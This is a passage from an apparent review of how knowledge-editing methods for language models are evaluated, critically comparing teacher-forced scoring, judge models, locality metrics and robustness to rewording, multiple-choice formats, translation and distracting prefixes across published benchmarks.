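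The next column shows results without teacher forcing. Teacher forcing can give credit even to an edit that has failed completely. In a hypothetical example, the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name counts as one token. After the edit, the model would still answer "Marie Curie".

| Text the evaluator supplies | Model's most probable next token | Correct token | Mark |
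|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Marie | Wilhelm | 0 |
| The question, then "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Conrad | 1 |
| The question, then "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen | 1 |

The edit scores two thirds, but a user would read "Marie Curie". The two marks come from what the model already knew about how Röntgen's name continues, not from the edit. If every record had this result, a method could report 67% efficacy without producing a single right answer.

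Teacher forcing makes little difference when the model would have begun its answer correctly anyway, so it inflates scores most for the edits that most need checking. Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by only 1.8 points on the bare editing question. With the instruction, removing it lowers ROME's score by 7.9 points and that of WISE, a weaker method on this test, by 24.6.

Counting matching tokens gives partial credit even without teacher forcing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a case from a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The target was "trance", which the model's vocabulary splits into "tr" and "ance". The edited model wrote "dance", which is wrong but matches half the target's tokens. The gap between partial and complete matches widened as targets grew longer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment,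 the judge's all-or-nothing scoring lowers the scores by 3 to 11 points.

The last drop in scores comes from letting the model stop by itself. Every method loses 17 to 37 points except GRACE, whose score was already near zero. Many models gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, whose target was "April 1st", wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

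### Failure to learn or failure to stop?

A model that outputs Röntgen's name three times has, in some sense, learned the fact. If most of the failures were like this, the 38.5% would be a poor measure of whether edits work.

The results on the bare editing question support the objection. When Yang and colleagues let the models continue from their own tokens but still cut the answers at the target's length, the judge accepted 100% of FT-M's answers, 95.4% of ROME's and 88.6% of MEMIT's. Without the cut, it accepted 20.2%, 47.8% and 46.1%. The models usually gave the right answer first, then made errors in the text that followed. This happens on the editing prompt itself, so it is not template overfitting. A likely cause is that ROME and MEMIT optimise the probability of the target's tokens and nothing that follows them.

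But failure to stop can't explain the whole fall, because the instruction also lowers the scores of answers cut at the target's length. The next table splits each method's total fall, in percentage points, into the effects of three successive changes. The first removes teacher forcing and partial credit but leaves the editing question unchanged, the second adds the instruction, and the third lets the model stop by itself.

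| Method | Total fall | Teacher forcing and partial credit | Instruction | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 47.2 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| ROME | 42.9 | 3.1 | 17.1 | 22.7 |
| MEMIT | 43.6 | 7.9 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| WISE | 80.0 | 20.8 | 21.8 | 37.4 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 0.6 | 98.9 | 0.3 |

Only the instruction column, where the prompt changes, measures template overfitting. On average across FT-M, ROME and MEMIT, changing the prompt accounts for 20 of the 45 points lost. Failure to stop generating accounts for another 21, and lenient marking of answers to the original question accounts for the remaining 4.

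GRACE's failure is almost entirely overfitting. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores of GRACE and WISE mainly to errors added after a correct answer, but their own results contradict this for GRACE. With the instruction present, its answer is right in 0.3% of cases even when the evaluator cuts the output to the target's length.

The usual scoring also hides most of the overfitting. Under teacher forcing and token match, adding the instruction appears to lower ROME's score by 5.5 points and FT-M's by 6.3. When the model has to produce the whole answer itself, the same instruction lowers them by 17.1 and 24.9 points. A researcher who tests new prompts but keeps the old scoring would therefore miss about two thirds to three quarters of the drop.

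This split is approximate because it depends on the order of the changes. If the model is left to stop by itself from the start, adding the instruction raises ROME's score from 47.8% to 55.6%, since the instruction helps the model end its answer. Some of the instruction column may also reflect wording, because an answer that began "The answer is" would lose the name when truncated. QAEdit contains only questions that the unedited model got wrong, so it provides no baseline for how often that model keeps writing after a right answer.

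One polite instruction changes the prompt only slightly, so the effect of template overfitting could be larger than 20 points. The experiment also covers only single edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession, average success fell to about 10%.

### One set of edits, three scores

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, RLEdit (an editor trained by reinforcement learning) and UltraEdit (which needs no training). They scored the same edits by teacher forcing, by exact match with the model's own output and by a judge model.

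| Method | Teacher forcing | Exact match | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The unedited model, in the top row, already scores 45.7% under teacher forcing, so a method that did nothing would appear to succeed almost half the time. Teacher forcing also narrows the gaps between high-scoring methods. AlphaEdit leads UltraEdit by 6 points under teacher forcing, but by 20 under exact match and 28 under the judge's scoring.

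Exact match errs in the other direction, since it rejects synonyms and differences of format. This probably explains why AlphaEdit does better with the judge. RLEdit does worse with the judge, although a competent judge should accept an exact match. The two scores probably come from different text, because Gu and colleagues used an instruction prompt from Yang and colleagues for the judge. RLEdit's loss of 14 points may therefore again come from both the changed prompt and surplus text.

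Gu and colleagues expect judge models' verdicts to be biased because most targets are shorter than five tokens, while the outputs to be graded can run to 512. Judges also differ in how often they agree with people. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 200 examples. Depending on the dataset, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the human raters in 90 to 96% of cases, and the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct in only 63 to 76%.

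Searching the output for the target agreed with the raters in 88 to 92% of cases, but accidental matches become more likely as the text gets longer. In one example, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the target was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, then added that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success.

Scoring practice has begun to change. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats autoregressive decoding as a core measure, and notes that methods often do well under teacher forcing but much worse in free generation after aggressive changes to the weights. *HoReN* (2026) also lets the model continue from its own tokens, but it fixes the output at the target's length and counts matching tokens, so it can't detect a model that would keep generating past the end of the target. Ye and colleagues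 point out that EasyEdit, a widely used software package for editing experiments, scores even its reasoning questions by teacher forcing.

### Beating one rival

CounterFact's rule can pass an edit whose target is not the model's top answer, or has not even become more probable. For example, if the Gazi University edit cuts Ankara from 40% to 1% and leaves Glasgow at 2%, the record counts as a success.

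Pohl and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, 16 CounterFact facts at a time, and scored the edited model in three ways. It scored 86.6% by the CounterFact rule, 46.2% when they checked whether the first 20 generated tokens contained the expected answer, and 31.2% when they counted how many of the answer's tokens the model ranked most likely. Even the unedited model scored 61.4% by the CounterFact rule, presumably because the test prompts include neighbours whose answers should stay the same.

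The scoring rule also changed which method ranked first. Pohl and colleagues compared MEMIT with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and with two methods that put the new fact in the prompt. Of the four, MEMIT ranked first under the CounterFact rule, third when scored on generated text, and last when scored on the top token.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* scored AlphaEdit's edits both by the CounterFact rule and by exact match with the target, and found a much smaller gap between the two scores.

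| Dataset and model | CounterFact rule | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96.4 | 86.0 |
| WikiCounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 92.4 | 65.4 |
| WikiCounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.7 | 42.0 |

These scores cover only the editing prompt, where edits are strongest, whereas Pohl and colleagues' figures appear to pool the different kinds of test prompt. CounterFact's rule adds only a few points to efficacy on the CounterFact dataset with a newer model, but it more than doubles the score for Qwen on WikiCounterFact, another dataset of false facts.

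*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* also objects that the usual success rates only use prompts for which the edit target is the correct answer. A model that gave the target whenever the subject's name appeared would get perfect efficacy and paraphrase scores. Only the locality score could reveal the fault, but its standard questions are about other subjects, so they don't test for it.

### What the locality score measures

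Locality scores compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's, not with the answers it gave before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a judge model compare its answers with the dataset's. Only about 33% agreed.

They then computed the usual teacher-forced score for both groups. It was 40.6% where the model knew the answer and 37.6% where it didn't. Knowing the fact added only three points, so nearly all of the score came from something else, such as how easy it is to guess the rest of a name from its beginning. The score is therefore unlikely to show when an edit has destroyed a fact the model knew.

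Liu and colleagues tested this by varying the MEMIT setting that controls how strongly it protects existing knowledge. They varied it by a factor of 10,000 while making 2,000 zsRE edits in one batch. The usual locality score stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, slightly above the unedited model's 38.5%. But agreement with the unedited model, measured as the share of locality questions on which both models had the same most probable next token, fell from 82.6% to 29.4%.

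They propose to measure that kind of change instead. Let *S*ₖ(*q*) be the *k* most probable next tokens after question *q* before the edit, and *S*ₖ\*(*q*) the same set afterwards. The new locality score is the overlap

$$\frac{|S_k(q)\cap S_k^{*}(q)|}{k}$$

The new score needs no official answers and can reverse a comparison between methods. On zsRE, the usual score puts AlphaEdit ahead of MEMIT, 45.3% to 43.3%, but the new score with *k* = 1 puts MEMIT ahead, 46.0% to 32.6%. The new score also ranks ten editing methods in nearly the same order on zsRE and CounterFact (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order), while the usual teacher-forced and two-candidate scores produce almost unrelated rankings (−0.09).

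The overlap also compares only the first token of the answer, so it can mistake a change in wording for a change in fact. If the unedited model begins "The actor was" and the edited model begins with the actor's name, the overlap counts a change even though the fact is intact. Something like this probably happened on zsRE, where every edit installs a bare answer. The share of locality questions answered with exactly the official string rose from 0.2% before editing to about 5% after it, so some of the apparent damage may be a change in style.

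## Does an edit survive rewording and a change of question format?

Edits made with the better weight-editing methods usually survive when a question is reworded as another question in the same language. They hold up much less well when the question is turned into an unfinished sentence or a multiple-choice item, or translated into another language. Benchmarks mix these changes in different proportions, so the same method can look robust on zsRE and fragile on CounterFact.

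### How much does rewording cost?

Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on three models, scoring both the editing prompts and rewordings of them. Under the usual scoring, the average fell from 95.6% on editing prompts to 79.2% on rewordings for zsRE, and from 96.5% to 40.5% for CounterFact. GRACE lowers the rewording averages because it fails on most rewordings. Without it, the scores fall from about 95% to 90% on zsRE and from 96% to 47% on CounterFact.

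The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, with the percentage for editing prompts first and for rewordings second. Under the strict scoring, the model receives an instruction, writes its own answer and stops by itself.

| Method | zsRE, usual | CounterFact, usual | zsRE, strict | CounterFact, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 99.5 | 100.0 → 58.8 | 70.6 → 69.8 | 91.6 → 61.3 |
| ROME | 99.6 → 97.1 | 99.9 → 42.2 | 82.0 → 78.9 | 87.7 → 49.1 |
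| MEMIT | 98.2 → 96.1 | 99.8 → 51.6 | 80.3 → 78.1 | 88.2 → 55.7 |
| WISE | 85.9 → 82.5 | 80.7 → 50.8 | 9.1 → 7.5 | 21.2 → 7.5 |
| GRACE | 99.9 → 26.1 | 100.0 → 0.8 | 3.6 → 3.2 | 0.8 → 0.5 |

The most likely reason for the difference is that CounterFact's rewordings differ more from the template. They often put unrelated text in front of the prompt, while zsRE's only rephrase the question. Results on QAEdit support this explanation. Its rewordings, which GPT-4 wrote, also turn one question into another ("To whom was Grete Stern married?" becomes "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"), and the average falls from 95.6% to 77.9%, a drop similar to the one on zsRE.

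Teacher forcing also inflates scores on zsRE. GRACE rarely acts on a reworded prompt, so its scores on those prompts, 26.1% on zsRE and 0.8% on CounterFact, roughly indicate what the unedited model would get. Strict scoring removes nearly all of zsRE's advantage, yet ROME still loses only 3 points to rewording on zsRE, compared with 39 on CounterFact. Part of that gap may come from CounterFact's false targets, which have to compete with an answer the model has already learned.

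ROME's 42.2% on CounterFact rewordings is far below the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues reported. They used a different model, GPT-2 XL, but the scoring rule probably matters more. The CounterFact rule only requires the new object to become more probable than the old one, while Yang and colleagues' scoring requires it to be the model's top prediction. On many rewordings, the edit apparently meets the first requirement but not the second. Strict scoring actually raises the reworded CounterFact scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 2 to 7 points, presumably because a judge accepts a correct answer even if it comes a few words late.

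### From a question to an unfinished sentence

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* gave early evidence that edits can fail when the question format changes. To check whether zsRE suits models that only complete text, it took facts that had been successfully edited in as questions and tested them again as sentences to complete. The model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time.

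In one example, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to answer "The college Herb Pomeroy attended was what?" with "Harvard University". But when given "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of", the edited model continued with "Oxford University". The paper concludes that editing with zsRE questions trains a model to answer questions without making the fact part of its ordinary text generation. Its main experiments use CounterFact.

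The 70% is a rough figure, since the paper reports neither the number of facts tested nor a baseline for facts the model already knew. Some of the completion prompts are awkward. After an edit that set Martha Neumark's date of birth to "1904", the test prompt was "Martha Neumark was born on", which calls for a day and month before the year. The model's output, "April 15, 1869", had the wrong year, but a scorer that looked for "1904" immediately after the prompt would have failed a correct answer too. In both examples, the subject's name also moves to the start of the prompt, which changes the text before it and so the key ROME relies on.

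### Multiple choice

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On ordinary rewordings of the editing questions, exact match with the model's own output fell by only 8 to 10 points. They then tested a larger change of format by asking each question as a choice between the unedited model's answer and the edit target. For the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, for example, the options were "Aubert", the unedited model's answer, and John Russell Hind, the target. A second version added a third option, "I am uncertain / not sure".

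In some runs, a short passage preceded the question. It supported the old answer, the edit target or a third answer, or covered an unrelated topic. The unedited model wrote the passages supporting its old answer, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the others. The table compares free generation with the two-option test. Figures are percentages of cases in which the model gave or chose the edit target.

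| Model | Free generation | Choice, no passage | Passage for old answer | Passage for target | Passage for third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases in which the edited model generates the target but doesn't choose it. They don't give an overall rate as a number, but its limits can be calculated from the table. RLEdit's model generated the target in 72.5% of cases and chose it in 41.9%, so it must have generated the target without choosing it in at least 30.6% of cases, or about two fifths of the edits that passed the generation test. For UltraEdit, the minimum is 21.2% of cases, or over a third of the passes. For AlphaEdit, the rate can't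 exceed 20.6%, the share of cases in which its model didn't choose the target.

They also report that RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the target less often than the unedited model and were "uncertain" much more often. In the two-option figures, both chose the target slightly more often than the unedited model, so the first claim probably refers to the three-option version.

They interpret this to mean that RLEdit and UltraEdit changed the model's output without replacing its stored knowledge. The probabilities make this less obvious. After RLEdit, the log-probability of the new answer to the editing question was on average 8.17 higher than that of the old one, or odds of about 3,500 to 1. The edit had certainly changed something in the weights, but the change didn't carry over to a multiple-choice prompt that shows the old answer and asks for a letter.

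Multiple choice also has its own biases, as the unedited model's results show. Gu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model's own answer differed from the target, yet in multiple choice it chose the target a third of the time. Since the targets are true, it may have recognised some of them once it saw them. Adding an unrelated passage cut that share to 17.6%. Offering the "uncertain" option raised it to about 50%, which is odd, because an extra option should if anything draw choices away from the target.

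Gu and colleagues swapped the options and tried three wordings of the test to check whether the model preferred one position. The unedited model chose the target in 40.7% of cases when it came first and 38.4% when it came second, so order mattered little. But they report this check only for the unedited model. In the printed prompts for the main test, the old answer is always A and the target is always B. If editing made a model more likely to answer "A" whatever the question, the result would look like a failure to learn the fact.

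AlphaEdit scored about as well in multiple choice as in free generation. This shows that an edited model can pass the test, and it is the best argument against blaming the format alone. AlphaEdit may have done well because it changed layers 4 to 8, leaving more later layers to use the new fact than RLEdit and UltraEdit, which changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice, because the methods also differ in other ways.

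The passages had a stronger effect than any of the edits. A passage supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's share from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%, and a passage supporting the target raised every model to about 90%. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that edited memories are fragile. However, the model was prompted to use "the given information", and people who supply documents generally want the model to rely on them. The unedited model followed the passages too. AlphaEdit's low score with the opposing passage therefore shows that a contrary document can override the edit, but not that the edit failed.

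After an edit, the correct option is the target, but models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit often fail to choose it even after passing the test that uses the template. For template overfitting, this failure matters whether or not the old fact is still "in memory". A fairer measure of how often the edit causes the failure would shuffle the options for the edited models and include facts that the model knew before editing.

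### Questions the model first got wrong

All these tests are harder to interpret when the unedited model already gives the desired answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that unedited Llama2-7B scored 37.5% on zsRE and 61.4% on WikiBio, another editing dataset. Constrained fine-tuning scored 53.8% on zsRE, only 16 points more than the unedited model.

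HalluEditBench contains only questions that the model being edited gets wrong. It was built from 143,557 Wikidata facts. Those with more than one right answer were dropped, and the rest were turned into questions and put to three models. Each model got more than 12,000 wrong, and about 2,000 of these per model went into the benchmark, so every model starts at 0% on the editing questions. FT-M, which scores nearly 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of the errors of Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. Stricter scoring may explain part of that drop, since near-perfect scores are typical of evaluation with teacher forcing.

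HalluEditBench also tests each new fact with questions in other forms. In one record, the edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. The test questions include a rewording ("Who acts as the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?"), a multiple-choice question, a reversed question ("Of which company is Jakub Pachocki the Chief Scientist?") and two yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and Huang and colleagues checked them by hand.

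Of the seven methods tested, only one clearly improved on the unedited model across these forms, and it works by putting the new fact in the prompt. The other six helped marginally or did harm. GRACE scored best on the editing questions but did worse than the unedited model on every other type. If GRACE had only failed to match reworded questions to its edits, it would have left the unedited model's answers in place, so it probably also retrieved stored answers for questions they did not fit.

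These averages somewhat understate how well the weight-editing methods handle plain rewording, because they include reversed questions, which a one-directional edit has little chance of passing. The unedited models also scored well above zero on the new forms, since a model that misses a question in one wording often gets it right in another. Selecting questions the model originally got wrong therefore gives a clean baseline only for the editing prompt. For any other format, the evaluator still has to subtract the unedited model's score.

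### Medical exam questions

MedEditBench applies the same rule to medicine. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, took multiple-choice questions from medical datasets, kept those that a model got wrong and edited in the right answers. They then tested the model on the original questions and on new clinical scenarios that depend on the same medical fact. The scenarios average about 106 tokens, compared with 12 for a zsRE question. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from Indian medical entrance exams:

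| Method | Original question | New scenario |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 |
| AnyEdit | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| GRACE | 36.0 | 29.2 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 |

Chen and colleagues compare the first column with the efficacy of over 90% that these methods reach on general datasets and attribute the shortfall to superficial memorisation of bare answers. But the first column differs from the usual measure of efficacy because the test already departs from the edit's template. The edit installs the text of the answer, whereas the test shuffles the options and requires the model to write out its reasoning before choosing a letter. The low scores may therefore be due as much to the change of format as to the difficulty of medicine.

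The second column may also overstate what the edits achieved. GRACE should have little effect on a long scenario it has never seen, yet it scored 29.2% on questions that the unedited model had supposedly got wrong every time. Either GRACE applied its stored answers to these scenarios, or the unedited model would have got some of them right under the final test conditions. In the second case, it would be hard to tell from their scores whether ROME, MEMIT and AnyEdit had any effect.

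MedEditBench's other set has only 46 questions for this model, so the margin of error is about 14 points. MEMIT did better on that set's new scenarios (50.0%) than on its original questions (39.1%), but the difference is too small to interpret with so few questions.

### Other languages

Translating a question changes every word, often including the spelling of the subject's name. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) found that existing methods had difficulty carrying an edit from one language to another. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested the edits in four other languages. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in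 Urdu.

These scores use the lenient two-candidate rule, so the model would probably answer fewer of the translated questions correctly if it had to produce the answer itself. Still, the scores for Hindi, Chinese and Urdu seem to reflect some real transfer. MEMIT's edits mostly failed, with 5.2% in English, and its scores stayed below 14% in every language, which suggests that the new answer rarely wins without a working edit. ROME's results are less informative because it scored only 50.8% in English, lower than in German (72.6%). Verma and colleagues made the ROME edits at layer 20 and the others at layers 16 to 20, much later than usual, which may have weakened the edits.

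Their explanation uses β, a quantity from ROME's update formula that gives the share of an edit's change that reaches another prompt, computed from the two prompts' keys. From the English prompt to its German translation, β peaks at about 0.4, near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu translations, it stays below 0.08 in every layer.

A matching key would not be enough, however, if the other language needed a different change. Let *r*₁ be the change that the English edit writes, and *r*₂ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would write. Verma and colleagues split *r*₂ into a part along *r*₁ and a part at right angles to it, so *r*₂ = γ*r*₁ + *r*⊥. The English edit delivers β*r*₁, and the squared shortfall relative to the size of *r*₁ is

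$$\frac{\|r_2-\beta r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}=(\gamma-\beta)^2+\frac{\|r_\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

No value of β can reduce the last term, which they found to be the main obstacle. However, the shortfall only imperfectly predicts the answer a user would see, because many different value vectors can make a model produce the same word. An English edit may therefore work in German even if it differs greatly from the edit that a German prompt would have produced.

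## Does an edit survive other text placed before the question?

An unrelated sentence placed before the question does little harm to an edit. A sentence that hints at the old answer does more harm, and one that names the old answer can make the edited model revert to it. How often the model reverts depends on the editing method and on how researchers chose the sentences and scored the output.

### How CHED builds its prefixes

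To test edits in context, Park and colleagues built CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), which puts a sentence in front of CounterFact's editing prompts. For each record, they collected the Wikidata entries directly linked to the subject, the old object and the edit target. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the linked entries include "Magic Johnson" for the subject, "FIBA" (the international basketball federation) for the old object and "football" for the target.

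Rare words interfered with the edits most. MEMIT's edits succeeded in 88.0% of cases when the sentences used common words linked to the old object, but in only 72.7% when they used rare ones. Park and colleagues therefore took the ten rarest words in each group and kept the five closest in meaning to the relevant subject or object. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each one. This gave 314,385 prefixes for 21,782 facts. Another 326,730 prefixes contain the subject, the old object or the target itself.

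CHED is thus a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary conversation. Some of its sentences are odd, such as one in which "Yvonne Mosquito", an entry linked to Birmingham, became the star of documentaries about tropical diseases. But sentence quality hardly affects the result, because the linked word alone lowered MEMIT's success rate about as much as the whole sentence did (73.2% against 72.7%).

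### Results by type of prefix

Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits with each method. An edit passes if the model's next 50 tokens include the edit target but not the old object. PMET, JEEP and EMMET are relatives of MEMIT, and CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method, designed to withstand such prefixes. These are the pass rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Method | No prefix | Linked to subject | Linked to old object | Linked to target | Names old object | Names target |
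|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 | 0.4 | 40.1 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 88.0 | 46.4 | 93.6 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 76.3 | 36.0 | 85.2 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 72.1 | 35.9 | 82.3 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 67.1 | 63.7 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 93.4 | 78.0 | 95.3 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 89.0 | 83.1 | 93.2 | 55.4 | 95.1 |

MEMIT loses 18 points when the prefix hints at the old object and 44 when the prefix names it. The paper also reports a lower score of 69.1% for hints at the old object, but this comes from a separate run on 5,000 records without a prefix-free baseline. Scores with hints at the target were also about 10 points lower in that run, so the prefixes are probably not the reason for the lower score.

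EMMET looks the most robust, but its edits badly damaged the model. The edited model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 66.9% to 15.1%, and its specificity fell from 48.1% to 14.7%. A model that gives the edit target almost regardless of the prompt will also give it after a distracting sentence. FT-M has a similar problem, since the model it edited produced very repetitive text.

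The top row is a baseline for the other losses because it shows how easily a sentence can sway an unedited model. When the sentence named the target, the unedited model gave that answer 40.1% of the time, up from 1.3%, a shift of 39 points away from what it had learned in training. MEMIT's edits lost 44 points to a sentence naming the old object, which is not much more. Hints alone caused shifts of 12 points without an edit and 18 with one. Mistral-7B-Instruct shows the same pattern. An edited fact is therefore somewhat easier to override than an ordinary one, but much of the loss reflects how language models respond to any suggestive text.

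The scoring rule also inflates the losses. After an edit that changed Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch, the model's output was "Dutch", followed by a statement that he had a good understanding of French. The rule counts this as a failure, although the two statements are compatible. Other failures are real. After an edit that changed the language understood in Colombia to English, the output still gave Spanish as the official language. When only the first 10 tokens were checked, MEMIT scored 86.5% with hints at the old object, compared with 72.7% under the 50-token rule. Many of the failures must therefore come after an initially correct answer.

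### Text from the user

That further experiment compared two ways of presenting the prefix. In the first, the prefix and the editing prompt form one continuous passage without chat formatting, which Park and colleagues treat as text from the assistant. In the second, the prefix is a message from the user and the editing prompt begins the assistant's reply. The table gives MEMIT's pass rates in percent.

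| Prefix | Continuous text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| CHED sentence hinting at the old object | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Sentence built around a random word instead | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |

Moving a random sentence into the user's message lowers the score by 5 points, so the chat format itself does some harm. But the gap between a random sentence and a hint at the old object also grows, from 6 points to 13.5. Park and colleagues suggest that chat models learn in training to pay close attention to what users write, and their attention measurements are consistent with this. In the unedited model, the linked word received more attention than any other word in the prefix in 62% of cases when the prefix was continuous text, and in 69% when it was a user's message.

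### Later results on CHED

Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested three methods on CHED, including their own, SUIT, which restricts an edit to selected directions in the model's internal space. The next table shows the results beside the paper's main CounterFact scores for Llama-3, which were measured without a prefix.

| Method | No prefix | Average over six prefix types | Linked to old object | Names old object |
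|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 91.0 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| SUIT | 99.7 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 92.0 |

MEMIT's average is 16 points below AlphaEdit's, but MEMIT fails on nearly a quarter of the edits even without a prefix. Adding a prefix lowers the score by an average of about 2 points for MEMIT and 6 for the other two. A low score with a prefix is therefore weak evidence about robustness to prefixes unless the evaluator also reports the score without one.

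Naming the old object lowers MEMIT's score by only 3 points here, compared with 44 in the original CHED experiment. Scoring is a likely reason for the difference. The SUIT paper doesn't say how its CHED table was scored, but for its main results it checks only whether the model ranks each token of the target first. If the CHED table was scored the same way, an old answer that turns up later would not count against the edit. The two papers also edited different layers, with layer 3 alone in the first and layers 4 to 8 in the second.

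An edit can also depend too much on the text that came before the fact in training. Some methods train a model on a whole passage instead of a single statement, so the model learns each fact as a continuation of the sentences before it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited this way recalled facts poorly when asked about them directly, especially facts from late in the passage. Putting the original preceding text back before the question almost restored the probability of the right answer.

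### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term "superficial editing" for an edit that passes on the plain prompt but gives way to the old answer after certain prefixes. Their example changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. They used three kinds of prefix:

- a Wikipedia summary of the old object, up to three sentences long
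- the old object's name, repeated several times
- a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

They report how often the model's answer matches the old object, and how often the old object is more probable than the new one. The table gives the first measure, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact cases, where higher is worse. Every method had an efficacy of 95% to 100% on the plain prompt.

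| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit's 72.5% was measured only on cases where an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so it does not mean that nearly three quarters of AlphaEdit's edits fail in context. Xie and colleagues first selected facts that the unedited model knew. They edited these facts with each of the three methods separately, tried the prefixes and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. The pooled set has 1,011 cases from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE.

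Suppose 1,000 edits go through this filter, of which 60 revert under ROME and 100 revert under at least one of the three methods. The dataset then contains those 100 cases, and ROME's reversion rate on it is 60%, although only 6% of all its edits reverted. Xie and colleagues do not report how many cases they started with, so readers cannot calculate the rate across all edits.

The 72.5% also seems to come from only 91 prompts, since every summary-prefix score in the table is a multiple of 1/91. That would give it a margin of error of about nine points. The ranking of the methods depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MEMIT reverted after 74.2% of the summaries, slightly more often than AlphaEdit. Still, the results show that AlphaEdit is vulnerable on cases that were not selected for its own failures.

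### How the old answer comes back

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the same prompt with and without a prefix. They then copied internal states from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time, to see which changed the answer. The states that mattered were those at the last token of the subject's name in the earlier layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers.

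The prefix weakens the new fact at the subject's position. Xie and colleagues read the intermediate states with the "logit lens", which converts a state from the middle of the network into word probabilities as if it were the final one. Adding a prefix lowered the new answer's probability in roughly layers 5 to 15. The new answer still ranked above the old one in those layers, so the prefix had not restored the old fact at this point. This fits the algebra of locate-then-edit methods, in which preceding text changes the subject's key and so can reduce how much of the edit takes effect.

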